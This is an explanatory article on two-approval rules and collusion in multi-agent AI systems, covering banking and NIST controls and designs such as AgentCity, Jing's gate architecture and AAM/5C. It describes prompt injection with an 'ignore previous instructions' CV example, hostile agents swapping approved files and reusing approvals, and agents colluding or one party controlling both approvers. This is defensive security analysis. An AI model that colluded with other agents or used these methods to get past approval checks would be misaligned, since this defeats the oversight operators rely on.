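# Collusion Between Roles That Jointly Authorise Actions in Multi-Agent AI Systems

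## What a two-approval rule is meant to do

A two-approval rule lets an action take effect only after two designated parties have agreed to it. Banks apply such rules to payments, armed forces apply them to nuclear weapons, and cloud computing companies offer them to customers who want a second person to review dangerous commands. Developers of AI systems have begun to borrow the idea. One AI agent proposes an action, another approves it, and the software checks that both agents have agreed before carrying it out. An attacker who takes over one agent should then be unable to do anything serious with it alone.

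A two-approval rule works only if the approvals come from two parties. Collusion, in the ordinary sense, is when separately controlled parties coordinate to defeat a rule that relies on their independence. Alternatively, one adversary can direct both approvers, which is known as single-adversary control. Some writers on AI security use "collusion" for both. The difference matters because a conspirator has to recruit a partner who may refuse or report the attempt, while an adversary who already directs both approvers does not have to recruit anyone.

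### Makers, checkers and missile crews

In a bank's payments department, one employee (the maker) enters a transfer and another (the checker) confirms it before any money moves. Bankers call this maker-checker, or the four-eyes principle. It is a form of separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that no one party can complete it alone. The practice began in bookkeeping, and the Clark-Wilson model formalised it for computers in 1987.

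Regulators often make a two-approval rule compulsory. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Internal Control Framework* groups segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures under the term "four-eyes". These precautions overlap but are not the same. Dual control of a vault might mean that two employees each know half of the combination, so both must be present to open it. When a cheque needs two signatures, the second executive may sign hours after the first, having seen only the cheque. The framework also requires banks to separate whole functions, including payments, reconciliation, accounting and audit. An employee who sends payments should not also match them against the accounts.

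If a maker types 480,000 where the invoice has 48,000, the checker only has to be attentive and competent to catch the error by reading the invoice. Theft by an insider is harder to stop. A maker who invents a supplier and orders a payment to it needs the checker's approval too, so the checker must be both attentive and unwilling to take a share. A criminal may also threaten an honest maker or steal the maker's password, and the resulting order looks like any other from that maker. The bank then relies on the criminal not having reached the checker as well, and on the checker examining the order on its merits instead of trusting the colleague who sent it.

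The two-person rule for nuclear weapons addresses similar dangers, but in a setting where a single failure would do far more harm. US Air Force policy uses the rule to prevent one person from launching a weapon, by accident or on purpose. When two officers in a Minuteman missile launch centre receive an order, they compare its code with one in a sealed envelope, called an authenticator. The envelope is kept in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. If the codes match, each officer inserts a launch key and they turn the keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another launch centre must then do the same, which brings the total to four locks and four keys.

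Much of this is physical engineering to stop a lone actor, including one who has overpowered a colleague. But in areas where Air Force policy forbids anyone to be alone with a critical weapon, both people present must also know the task, and each must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other.

However, the launch officers check only that the order is authentic, without judging whether it is wise, and nobody has to countersign the US president's decision to give it. Major Harold Hering once asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him for asking. The two-person rule applies to crews in silos and submarines, so a bad decision further up the chain still reaches them as a valid order.

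### What the security standards require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of safeguards from which organisations choose the ones that fit their systems. It treats separation of duties and dual approval as distinct controls.

NIST's control AC-5, on separation of duties, requires an organisation to identify and document which duties need separating, and then set people's access rights to match. NIST's commentary says, for example, that the staff who administer access control should not also administer the audit functions, since they could then tamper with the records of how people used the permissions they granted. NIST also advises organisations to consider all their systems together, because a violation can span several of them. An employee might be only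 a maker in the payments system but have administrator rights in the system that assigns checkers.

NIST says that separation of duties (AC-5) "helps to reduce the risk of malevolent activity without collusion". The control makes it harder for one person to do harm alone, but NIST does not present it as a defence against two people who have agreed to act together.

NIST's dual authorisation control, AC-3(2), is an optional addition to its basic control on access. The organisation lists commands or other actions that the system must not execute until two authorised individuals have approved them. NIST also refers readers to its controls on backups and on wiping storage media, both of which involve commands that can permanently destroy data.

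To reduce the risk of collusion, NIST suggests that organisations consider rotating approval duties among staff. Presumably this is because a dishonest maker who always works with the same checker has to corrupt only that person, once, while a maker who cannot predict the next checker would have to corrupt most of the department. NIST also tells organisations to weigh the risk of requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety calls for an immediate response. Either approver can block an action, even just by being unavailable.

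AC-5 describes dividing functions among "different individuals or roles", while AC-3(2) calls for two individuals. A role is a function in a workflow, such as proposing or approving, with its own permissions. The difference in wording hardly matters for people but could matter a good deal for software. In an office, two roles usually mean two people, and someone would notice if they didn't, whereas a computer can fill any number of roles.

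NIST last updated the catalogue in August 2025, in a minor release that changed neither control. It is preparing guidance for AI through its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project to tailor the existing controls to several uses of AI. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, a term that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US agencies to adopt. Systems of several AI agents are one of the project's five proposed use cases, but as of October 2026 NIST had not yet developed that part.

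One group outside government has already applied AC-3(2) to AI, though with people as the approvers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out how an AI company might protect its most valuable models from the world's most capable state hackers. The standard is meant for attacks comparable to a thousand experts working for years on a budget of up to a billion dollars. Such attackers would mainly want the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which are enough to run a copy of the model on suitable hardware.

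The standard, a preliminary draft from March 2026, reproduces NIST's text and adds to it. Companies still choose which operations need two approvals, with emphasis on those that involve the protected models or the cryptographic keys guarding them. For any operation on the weights, at least one approver must be a custodian with the highest of five clearance levels. Technology has to enforce the rule, either through a workflow that requires several approvals or through split knowledge, in which each person holds part of a secret and neither part is useful alone. Two authorised people must also be present at all times in the areas that house the protected systems.

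Thiergart and colleagues justify these design requirements on the grounds that a private company cannot vet its staff as deeply as a government can, so it should avoid depending on any one employee. They also count misaligned or compromised AI models as a distinct form of insider threat, but leave specific measures against it to later versions. The requirements come from a draft and are based on expert judgement, not on measurements of how many thefts a second approver prevents.

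### Two agents and one payment

Suppose two AI agents, A and B, run a company's payments desk, and the company's bank pays only if both sign. The company owes a supplier 48,000 euros, and the supplier's bank details have just changed.

An AI agent is a system that takes in information, acts on its surroundings and pursues a goal with some autonomy. Such a system typically combines at least one generative AI model with software that gives the model tools, according to the definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance that NIST wrote with the US security agencies NSA and CISA. Agent A's tools might be access to the company's mailbox, its invoices and a form for payment orders. A multi-agent system contains several agents and software that organises how they interact, for instance by passing A's finished order to B.

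Agent A reads the invoice and the notice about the new bank details, and writes a payment order with the supplier's name, the new account number, the amount and the invoice number. It then signs the order with a digital signature, which depends on a pair of matching keys. A's software keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute the signature from the order. The bank holds the public key, which can be used to check the signature but not to produce one. If anyone alters the order after A has signed it, the check fails.

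In practice the software signs a hash of the order rather than the order itself. A hash is a short value of fixed length that a standard formula computes from a document of any size. Changing one digit of the account number produces a different hash, and a good formula makes it impractical to find two documents with the same hash. A signature on the hash therefore commits the signer to every character of the order.

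Agent B receives the order, compares it with the invoice and the supplier's record, and signs the same order with a key of its own. The bank now runs its test. Write $m$ for the order, $s_A$ and $s_B$ for the two signatures, and $V$ for the checking procedure, which returns 1 when a signature is valid for a given public key and document. The bank pays only if

$$V(pk_A, m, s_A) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad V(pk_B, m, s_B) = 1,$$

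where $pk_A$ and $pk_B$ are the public keys it has on file. The same $m$ appears in both conditions, so a signature from B on some other order would not do. This is a dual-signature requirement: the action takes effect only when two designated roles have both signed it. A and B fill the co-authorising roles, the two whose signatures the rule demands.

The bank recognises A and B only by their keys. Each key is an identity, which is what a system uses to recognise whoever fills a role. An identity's controller is the party that actually decides what the identity does. Normally, the company controls both identities through the instructions it has given each agent.

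A company that paid in cryptocurrency could use a smart contract instead of a bank. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and it can hold funds and release them automatically when its conditions are met. The contract could run the same test on the two signatures, but there would be no bank employee who might hesitate over an odd payment or try to recall it afterwards.

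The dangers that maker-checker addresses in a bank all have counterparts here. Agent A may make an honest error, such as copying a digit wrongly. It may also act without instruction. NIST, NSA and CISA call it a control incident when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or safeguards, and their examples include unauthorised financial transactions. An agent that does this is in roughly the position of a dishonest insider, whether or not software can be dishonest.

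An agent that has fallen to prompt injection is like the clerk under a criminal's influence. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses an AI model to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. David C explains that a language model receives its developer's instructions and the outsider's text as one stream and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between the two. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, an older attack on databases, but David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a reliable cure and advises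 developers to limit the damage a misled model can do. Requiring a second approval is one way to try to do this.

### The assumption underneath

The classic argument for requiring two keys comes from the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, who in 1975 listed eight principles for protecting information in computers. They called the two-key principle separation of privilege and gave bank deposit boxes and nuclear launch as examples. Once a mechanism needs two keys, they argued, its owner can keep the keys apart and entrust each to a different person, organisation or program, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to get past it.

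The promise is about single events, and it depends on someone actually having separated the keys. It does not cover an accident that affects both key-holders, or one lie that both of them believe. Suppose, for illustration, that agent A proposes a bad order once in every hundred payments, and that agent B lets through one bad order in a hundred. If B's lapses are independent of A's, the bank makes one bad payment in ten thousand. If whatever misleads A always misleads B too, the bank makes one in a hundred, as many as it would without B. The bank's test gives the same result in both cases, because it covers only the signatures and the order. The company therefore has to assume that A and B will not fail together, or find some other way to establish it.

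## How AI agent systems divide the power to authorise

On the payments desk, agents A and B share one decision and the bank handles everything else. A larger system of agents must also assign the powers to set the rules, turn an approval into a running program, and stop that program. Three designs from 2026 divide these powers differently. In AgentCity the second approver is another AI agent, while in the other two designs it is a program that applies fixed rules. Only one of the three designs comes with experimental results.

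### AgentCity: two agents sign the plan

Ruan (2026) criticised existing multi-agent systems in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* for letting the same agent plan a task, carry it out and judge the result, and proposed separating these powers as a constitution does. AgentCity, a design published in April 2026, applies the idea to agents that belong to different owners and meet on the open internet, where no single company can supervise them all. Agents legislate by agreeing on smart contracts, software executes within those contracts, and humans adjudicate when something goes wrong. Every agent has a registered owner, called its human principal, who bears the penalties for its misconduct.

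"Legislation" here is mostly project planning. The agents produce a contract specification that lists a job's tasks, their order, the software that will do each one, the budgets and the method of checking the results. Once the contract is on the blockchain, it releases each task only when the earlier ones are complete. Nobody has to approve the plan again, so an attacker who controls the specification controls most of what follows.

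Five kinds of agent write the specification. They exchange seven types of message, each with a fixed format and conditions it must meet before the session can move on. AgentCity illustrates the sequence with a small job that involves fetching a list of web pages, classifying each page by topic, and compiling a report.

1. **MSG_TYPE_1.** The Registry Agent opens the session and announces the minimum reputation for taking part, which is 400 out of 1,000 in the example.
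2. **MSG_TYPE_2.** Each agent replies with a signature that proves its identity and with evidence of its reputation from the blockchain.
3. **MSG_TYPE_3.** The Legislative Agent proposes a plan with three tasks and a budget. Three services are to classify the pages separately, and the contract will accept a result on which two of them agree.
4. **MSG_TYPE_4.** Producer Agents bid for the tasks. Each bid identifies the exact software by its hash and puts up a deposit, which the producer can lose if the work fails.
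5. **MSG_TYPE_5.** The Regulatory Agent announces which bids it has accepted and signs the decision.
6. **MSG_TYPE_6.** The Codification Agent turns the plan and the accepted bids into a specification for the contract code, and attaches a proof that it respects limits set by humans, for instance on spending.
7. **MSG_TYPE_7.** The Legislative Agent sends the final approval, which is valid only if the Regulatory Agent has signed it too. The Codification Agent can then start deployment.

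The Legislative and Regulatory Agents therefore fill the co-authorising roles. Neither can deploy a contract alone, and the session fails if the approval does not arrive within five minutes. The Regulatory Agent has already signed once, at MSG_TYPE_5, before the specification existed. Requiring a second signature lets it object if the Codification Agent has departed from the accepted assignments. The specification must also pass a Codification Audit, which consists of automated checks, with human review for the riskiest jobs.

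Each agent holds a signing key for its own registered identity. Human adjudicators register the administrative agents and give each one a list of permitted operations. The Legislative Agent may propose a plan but not bid for work under it, and the Regulatory Agent may accept bids but not rearrange the tasks. These limits formally separate the two agents' duties, so that neither signer can do the other's job or profit directly from the work it approves.

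The conditions for MSG_TYPE_7 require the Legislative Agent's signature to verify, but require the Regulatory Agent's only to be present. A programmer who followed them literally would accept any string of characters as the Regulatory Agent's signature. The designers presumably want the software to verify both, because they describe the pair as cryptographic evidence that both roles approved. The conditions for registering an administrative agent also do not require the two signers to have different human principals.

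A more instructive weakness in the worked example is that one producer can decide the classification by itself. Only two producers bid, and one of them supplies two of the three classifying services, which is enough because only two results have to match. The Regulatory Agent accepts the bids anyway and notes that there is no monopoly.

It reaches that conclusion with a fairness score, which measures how evenly the producers share the work:

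$$\text{fairness} = 1000\left(1 - \frac{H - H_{\min}}{1 - H_{\min}}\right).$$

Here $H$ is the sum of the squares of the producers' shares, and $H_{\min}$ is its value when all shares are equal. In the example, one producer wins three of the five assignments and the other wins two, so $H = 0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. With two producers, $H_{\min}$ is 0.5, which gives a score of 960. The example reports 780, presumably as an illustration rather than program output. Both scores are well above the minimum acceptable score of 600. The score covers the whole job, so it cannot show that one producer holds a majority on the single task where independence mattered.

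AgentCity can require more approvals for larger jobs. When several organisations take part, each may have its own Regulatory Agent, and by default $\lceil R/2 \rceil + 1$ of the $R$ Regulatory Agents must approve, which is three out of three or four out of five. AgentCity also provides for a vote among the producers before codification, in which a proposal needs at least five sponsors and a turnout of 60%.

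The designers mostly assume that the two signers won't collude. The main text treats the Registry, Legislative, Regulatory and Codification Agents as trusted infrastructure, and its analysis of hostile agents covers the producers instead. An appendix states, as non-guarantee NP-6, that the rule fails if one adversary controls both signers. A panel of human adjudicators can freeze operations in that case.

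The April 2026 version reports no experimental results. It sets out 25 hypotheses, with the thresholds at which each would fail, for simulations of up to 1,000 agents. In one planned test, five agents are told to submit identical rankings in a vote, and the system has to detect them. The designers acknowledge that identical rankings are the easiest form of coordination to detect. The five agents are also ordinary voters, so even a perfect result would not show what happens when the Legislative and Regulatory Agents work together. A pilot with five agents and mock contracts showed only that the experiment was feasible.

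### Jing: a fixed program as the approver

An AI agent can approve a bad plan because someone has deceived it or because it shares the proposer's mistake. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) avoids some of these failures by giving approval power to a program that contains no language model. Its setting is also simpler than AgentCity's, with one agent that has real privileges on one computer and can run commands and change files.

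Jing's Three-Department Governance Architecture places four roles between the agent and the operating system. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate rules on it, an executor carries it out, and an auditor later reviews the records. Jing compares this design to the Three Departments of imperial China, which drafted, reviewed and executed policy.

To delete a file, for example, the agent can submit an ordinary text command or a structured intent, a form that names an operation from a fixed list and gives the file's full path. The form is easier to judge because a text command can refer to the same file in many ways, for instance through an abbreviated name or a link from another folder. The gate compares the request with a policy of 17 rules and returns ALLOW, ASK or DENY. ASK means that a human has to approve the request on the spot, and no reply counts as refusal. If the request is approved,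 the executor checks the approval again and runs the action. A sandbox, the operating system's own restriction on what the agent can access, may still block it.

Jing assumes that the agent is hostile or that an attacker has taken it over by prompt injection. The agent can disguise commands, tamper with files after the gate has approved them, and forge or reuse approvals. It cannot change the gate, the policy or the record of decisions, because they are outside the area it can write to. The design therefore relies on the gate being correct and out of the agent's reach, rather than on a second, honest agent.

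### What exactly an approval covers

The bank in the payments example checks both signatures against the same order. This is harder to arrange in a computer, because the file may change between approval and execution. In Jing's first implementation, an approval covered a hash of the agent's stated intent, so the agent could obtain approval for a harmless script, replace the script's contents, and have the executor run the new version.

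In a test of seven variations of this attack, two deleted a decoy file. Jing then had the gate record a hash of the file itself, and had both the gate and the executor recompute it before the file ran. After that change, none of the seven attacks ran. In the wider benchmark of 31 cases of tampering and misuse of approvals, the executor's check raised the share that the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

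An approval also has to expire after one use. An earlier version of Jing's system blocked only 77.8% of the agent's attempts to reuse an old approval. The figure rose to 100% when Jing made each approval valid for a single use. The executor records the use itself, so a fault elsewhere in the system cannot leave a used approval valid. Agents A and B would need the same protection, because without it someone could send the bank the same correctly signed order for 48,000 euros twice.

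Jing found four defects in the implementation, including these two, all through experiments. Reviewing the design had revealed none of them. One of the other two was a programming error that made the gate reject certain requests automatically, which looked like unusually strict security in the totals.

### How much the separation achieved

The benchmark's 313 cases consist of 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 dangerous operations in disguise, the 31 cases of tampering and misuse, and 32 deliberate faults such as a missing policy file. Jing compared eight variants of the system, from an agent with no controls to the full deployed version.

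The main measure is the share of disguised attacks that get through. Jing excluded five of the 122 because they could never have run on any system. The table shows four of the variants.

| Variant | Attacks that succeeded, out of 117 | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent acts directly | 115 | 98.3% |
| Gate that inspects text commands | 51 | 43.6% |
| Full four-role architecture | 36 | 30.8% |
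| Full architecture with sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

The gate made the largest difference, but the sandbox stopped three-quarters of the attacks that the full architecture had let through. The sandbox blocks the agent's access to certain files regardless of whether an action is sensible, so it is not an approver. Jing says it would be a mistake to credit the whole improvement to the separation of roles.

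The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. To check it, Jing ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox and could assess its response to 66. Five of those 66 attacks (7.6%) took effect. The two rates are close mostly by luck, since the model had predicted that five attacks would succeed, but none of them were the five that did. One of the real successes deleted a file on a different disk volume, where the sandbox did not restrict deletion. Jing also repeated the attacks with the real sandbox switched off. Of the 88 attacks that could be compared, 45 that the sandbox had stopped now succeeded, and none that had succeeded now failed. These results are good evidence that the sandbox helps a lot, but weaker evidence about which attacks still get past it.

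The protection has a cost. The deployed system refused 6 of the 54 normal tasks, a false-denial rate of 11.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.2% to 22.2%. The gate had allowed all six. The refusals came from the sandbox, whose boundaries did not match the gate's: for instance, the gate's policy permits work in the temporary folder and the sandbox does not. (Jing's first count was 11 refusals, but five came from the model of the sandbox, which wrongly treated reading a file as writing to it.)

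To test whether it is enough to tell an agent to ask before doing anything dangerous, Jing gave three language models that instruction and had each judge 150 of the cases five times. Taking the majority of the five answers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 disguised attacks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash let through 56, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra let through all 59. Claude Opus 5 blocked one of 30 harmless tasks, and the other two blocked none. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

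These figures depend on how Jing counts requests for permission. When a model or the gate answered that a human should decide, Jing assumed that the agent would approve its own request and counted the action as executed. An attentive human reviewer would have stopped some of those attacks. The comparison therefore shows what happens when proposer and approver are effectively the same party. This is a fair test of a prompt on its own, but it understates how well a prompt combined with human review would work. The models were also tested on a smaller sample of cases than the architecture, and Jing treats the comparison as a rough indication.

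The auditor cannot stop an action, and it can review only what the system has recorded. The records were complete when one process wrote to them at a time, but 9.66% of entries disappeared when two wrote at once, and 31.32% when eight did. Jing fixed this with a lock that makes the processes take turns.

The experiments measure how well a fixed gate and a sandbox contain one hostile agent on one Windows computer. They do not test collusion between agents, and they give no estimate of what a second agent's signature would add or how often two agents would fail together. Jing does cite an industry analysis of the risk that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests by routing them through one another.

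### AAM/5C: permission flows from signed policies

Jing's design depends on the rules in the gate staying fixed. A large company cannot fix its rules, because its systems and needs keep changing. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) addresses this by dividing power over the policies that permit actions, as well as power over the individual actions. Goujon, an architect at IBM France, calls the model AAM/5C (Autonomic Architecture Model / 5 Capabilities). It is for companies with hundreds of connected software components, each with its own agent.

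The model has seven layers, numbered L1 to L7, but most authorisation happens in three of them. In one of Goujon's examples, a payments service has a newly discovered security flaw and no repair is available. The language model in L4 proposes to isolate the vulnerable software and keep payments running with fewer functions. Agents in L5 then negotiate with the other agents that the change affects, but the result is still only a proposal, even if they all agree.

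L6 contains a policy engine, a program that decides on the proposal by checking it against signed policies and always gives the same answer to the same input. It signs a record of its verdict, which Goujon calls an evaluation proof. L5 then issues a token that permits this one action for a limited time and contains a hash of the proof. A simple program called a policy enforcement point checks the token, logs the action and passes it to the layer that will carry it out. If any check fails, the system refuses the action.

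The keys follow the same division. L6 can sign a verdict but issues no tokens, and L5 issues tokens only on the basis of a verdict. No agent may issue, renew or extend a token for itself. An attacker who takes over the language model in L4 can therefore make harmful proposals but cannot authorise them. Goujon acknowledges that much of this is familiar. NIST's zero-trust architecture, a model for computer networks that trust no user or device by default, already separates the component that decides from those that issue and enforce permission. AAM/5C adds a cryptographic link from each token to a particular verdict.

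An agent may act without asking the central control system only when that system is unavailable. It may then use a "capability envelope", a limited permission that the system granted in advance. This keeps services running during a failure, but it lets agents act on a decision that may be out of date.

### Two signatures to widen, one to narrow

In AAM/5C, people write and revise the policies rather than approving each action. Under the dual-signature requirement, two humans must sign any policy change that widens what the agents may do, but either of them alone may narrow it.

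We can state the rule precisely by treating a policy as the set of actions it permits, with $P$ as the set before a change and $P'$ as the set after it. If $P' \subseteq P$, the change only removes permissions, and one signature is enough. If $P'$ contains any action not in $P$, the change needs two signatures. On this reading, a proposal that removes ten permissions and adds one counts as widening the policy, and so does a proposal to restore a permission removed yesterday.

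Goujon's rule avoids the delay that NIST warns dual approval can cause in emergencies, because one person who notices an agent misbehaving can withdraw its permissions without finding a colleague. A single dishonest signatory can withdraw permissions needlessly but cannot give the agents new powers.

Letting a single signatory remove permissions works best when doing less is the safe option, which isn't always the case. In the payments service example, one signatory could remove the agents' permission to isolate vulnerable software, leaving the flaw exposed until a human stepped in. Goujon recognises that policies restricting agents also leave them with fewer ways to respond to trouble, so the human organisation has to handle what they no longer can. A company might reasonably treat permissions to stop or contain something as a special case.

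The rule also shifts the need for independence from the agents to the people who sign. Two signatories who report to the same manager, or who both sign whatever the security team sends them, provide less protection than two independent ones. Goujon divides the human work of governance into separate roles and says that one person may not hold certain pairs of them.

### What Goujon claims about collusion

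Unusually, Goujon's book classifies each of its main claims as guaranteed by the architecture's construction, based on a reasoned heuristic, a design target, or measured. It reports no measured values.

The strongest guarantee is that every action admitted by an enforcement point carries a verified authorisation. This holds only if the enforcement point works correctly and stands on every path to execution, the keys are intact, and the action that runs is identical to the one it checked. Jing's experience with swapped files shows that the last condition takes work to meet. Goujon leaves it to future tests, starting with a pilot in a bank, to determine whether agents can get around the enforcement point in practice. Even those tests would miss an action that an agent persuaded a human or a script to take under the human's or script's own identity.

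Goujon gives a heuristic argument that dividing powers makes collusion difficult, and that no layer except L6 can broaden the permitted actions by itself, so long as intact components attest to the information L6 receives. The argument seems plausible, but it rests on the structure of the system and is not a proof. The division of powers also makes L6 the obvious place to attack, since the other layers would carry out its verdicts.

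The table compares the three designs. AgentCity relies most directly on two AI agents remaining independent. Neither its two-signature rule nor Goujon's comes with test results.

| | AgentCity | Three-Department architecture | AAM/5C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | The Legislative Agent drafts the plan, and Producer Agents bid for tasks | A planner acting for one agent | A language model in L4 |
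| Who approves | The Legislative and Regulatory Agents both sign | A rule-based gate, with a human for uncertain cases | A policy engine in L6 for each action, and two humans for wider policies |
| Who executes | Smart contracts and the producers' software | A separate executor inside a sandbox | The layer that holds the resource, after an enforcement point checks the token |
| Who holds the keys | Each agent has its own signing key | The gate issues single-use approvals and is out of the agent's reach | L6 signs verdicts and L5 issues tokens |
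| Collusion | Main text trusts both signers, and an appendix concedes the gap | Out of scope | Difficult, by a heuristic argument |
| Evidence | No experimental results as of April 2026 | Benchmark of 313 cases on one computer | Conceptual, with no measurements |

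## When two approvers count as one

AgentCity and the bank in the payments example both require signatures from two agents, but neither confirms that two separate parties control those agents. Checking this requires distinguishing between roles, identities and controllers.

A role, the key or account that fills it, and the party that controls that key or account are three separate things. Nobody needs to distinguish them in a small office, where one person usually has one job and one account. In software, it is easy for them not to match one to one. An administrator can give one key the permissions of both proposer and approver, and one company can hold two keys. A key can also pass to a new controller without any change in the register. For example, if a prompt injection makes agent A follow an outsider's instructions, A still signs with the same key, and the bank's records still show the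 company as its owner.

A rule requiring two approvals stops a lone wrongdoer only if different parties control the two approvers, but the software that enforces the rule can only compare the approvers' identities.

### What software can compare

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a rule for documents instead of payments. ContextNest is an open specification for collections of company documents that AI agents consult. Agents can read only published documents, so whoever publishes one can change what the agents do. For example, a procurement agent might screen vendors against a risk threshold in a policy document, and a new version with a higher threshold would let riskier vendors through.

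In ContextNest's governed mode, every new document starts as a draft, and its author may not publish it. If $\alpha(v)$ is the author of version $v$ and $\beta(v)$ is whoever publishes it, the rule is

$$\beta(v) \neq \alpha(v).$$

The rule applies even to a reviewer with full authority over the document. The check runs in the interface that changes a document's status, so a user cannot avoid it by modifying the application on their own computer. But governed mode is optional, and by default ContextNest approves new documents automatically, which suits a personal collection with a single author.

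ContextNest typically identifies people by email address, so it can reliably check that two addresses differ but not that they belong to different people. An employee who writes a policy from a personal account and publishes it from a team account satisfies the rule. Sulpovar and colleagues leave impersonation to separate identity checks, which they defer to future work. The rule still stops an author who has only one account, and that probably covers most people who would approve their own work to save time.

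Digital signatures are harder to fake than email accounts, but they do not show how many parties are signing. Suppose a payment order needs signatures from two keys. Whether two people hold one key each or one person holds both, the bank receives one order and two valid signatures, which it checks against the same two public keys. A test that uses only this information cannot distinguish one controller from two. Doing so requires other evidence, such as who generated the keys, where they are kept and who can replace them.

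### Policies that require several users

Computer scientists have a precise definition of separation of duties, although it counts users rather than controllers. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (2007), start with a sensitive task that needs the permissions $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and a minimum number of users, $k$. A system is safe if no group of $k-1$ users holds all the permissions between them:

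$$\text{perms}(u_1) \cup \dots \cup \text{perms}(u_{k-1}) \not\supseteq \{p_1, \dots, p_n\} \quad \text{for all users } u_1, \dots, u_{k-1}.$$

For $k = 2$, this means that no single user can complete the task.

Their example is a company that buys goods. Each purchase requires permissions to place the order, check the invoice against it, confirm that the goods have arrived, and authorise payment. The company has two policies: the task must require at least three users, and nobody may be able to both order and pay. Suppose Alice can confirm deliveries and authorise payments, while Bob can place orders and check invoices. Neither can both order and pay, but together they hold all four permissions, so two users can complete the task and the three-user policy fails.

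Most large systems assign permissions to roles, such as Finance or Warehouse, and then assign users to roles. An administrator can therefore enforce a policy by making certain pairs of roles mutually exclusive, so that no user can hold both. In the example, it is enough to keep anyone from holding more than one of Warehouse, Accounting and Finance, and to keep members of Finance out of Engineering and Quality, the two departments that can place orders.

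Li and colleagues stress the difference between the policy and the exclusions used to enforce it. If an administrator later gives Finance permission to place orders, every member of Finance can order and pay alone, even though nobody has broken an exclusion. It is quick to check that users respect the exclusions, but checking that the exclusions guarantee the policy is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. Li and colleagues proved that the problem is coNP-complete even when the policy requires only two users and each exclusion covers only two roles. For a two-user policy, an administrator can instead check each user's permissions directly to confirm that nobody has all the permissions the task requires, but must repeat the check whenever permissions change.

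Some systems use a weaker exclusion that lets a user belong to both roles but not use them in the same session. A user can get around this by logging out and logging in again under the other role. Similarly, a developer can call one language model twice, once to propose a payment and once to approve it. Each call involves only one role, but the same developer controls both calls.

Timing can also defeat the rule. Li and colleagues describe a user who orders goods, loses the permission to order, and then gains the permission to authorise payments. The user never holds both permissions at once, yet can now authorise payment for the earlier order. A company that moved an AI agent from proposing actions to approving them would need to make sure none of the agent's own proposals were still awaiting approval.

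This analysis takes the list of users as given. To apply it to AI agents, let $c(i)$ be the controller of identity $i$, and let a controller's permissions include everything that any of its identities may do. The policy should then require that no $k-1$ controllers together hold all the permissions a task needs. If $c(A) = c(B)$, one controller can complete a task that appears to need two users. The mathematics barely changes, but the system's records don't include $c$, so someone has to find out who or what controls each identity.

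### One party with many identities

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur considered whether networked computers with no prior knowledge of each other could tell for themselves if two identities belonged to different parties. In a Sybil attack, one party presents several identities as if they were independent. Douceur's model represents an identity as a hash of a public key, which anyone can create but nobody else can forge. Douceur concluded that the attack is always possible, except under unrealistic conditions, without a central authority to vouch that each party has only one identity.

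Two strangers can directly prove that they are separate parties only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. Because computers differ in power, a party with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as ten participants. The tests must also be simultaneous, or one party can take them one after another and gain as many identities as it likes.

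Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem. If the system accepts anyone whom $q$ members vouch for, an attacker who controls $q$ identities can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others.

A two-signature rule is an easy target because the attacker needs only two identities, and creating a second identity for an AI agent takes almost no effort. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that checks meant to limit each human to one account, such as biometrics, do not work for agents, which have no bodies and are easy to copy. No current standard for agents on blockchains guarantees that AI voters are distinct entities.

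The known full remedy is an authority that gives each party exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that this is the most commonly cited remedy, but that Douceur offers no method for the authority to ensure that each party has only one. A company that issues keys to its own two agents at least knows that it issued both. For open networks, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests giving each person at most one root credential and visibly tying every agent to a person. Other agents can then disregard fifty endorsements of a supplier if they all come from one person's agents.

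AgentCity already ties each agent to a human principal, so its designers could require the two signers to have different principals. This would stop an owner from openly registering both signers, but not from paying a friend to register one of them, and it would not stop an attacker who took over two agents with honest owners. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classes both running many valid identities and using someone else's credentials as spoofing. A register of owners addresses only the first, and only if the owners register honestly.

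### Trust domains and sufficient coalitions

Two approvers with different owners may still share an administrator, a supplier of updates or a help desk that resets passwords. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), who work for the Chinese security company Havenlon, account for these links by grouping the parts of a system into trust domains. A trust domain contains everything that one malicious or compromised controller could subvert, including code, keys, administration, updates and recovery. Two programs on different continents belong to one domain if the same administrator can rewrite both, while a single device can contain more than one domain if nobody controls all of it.

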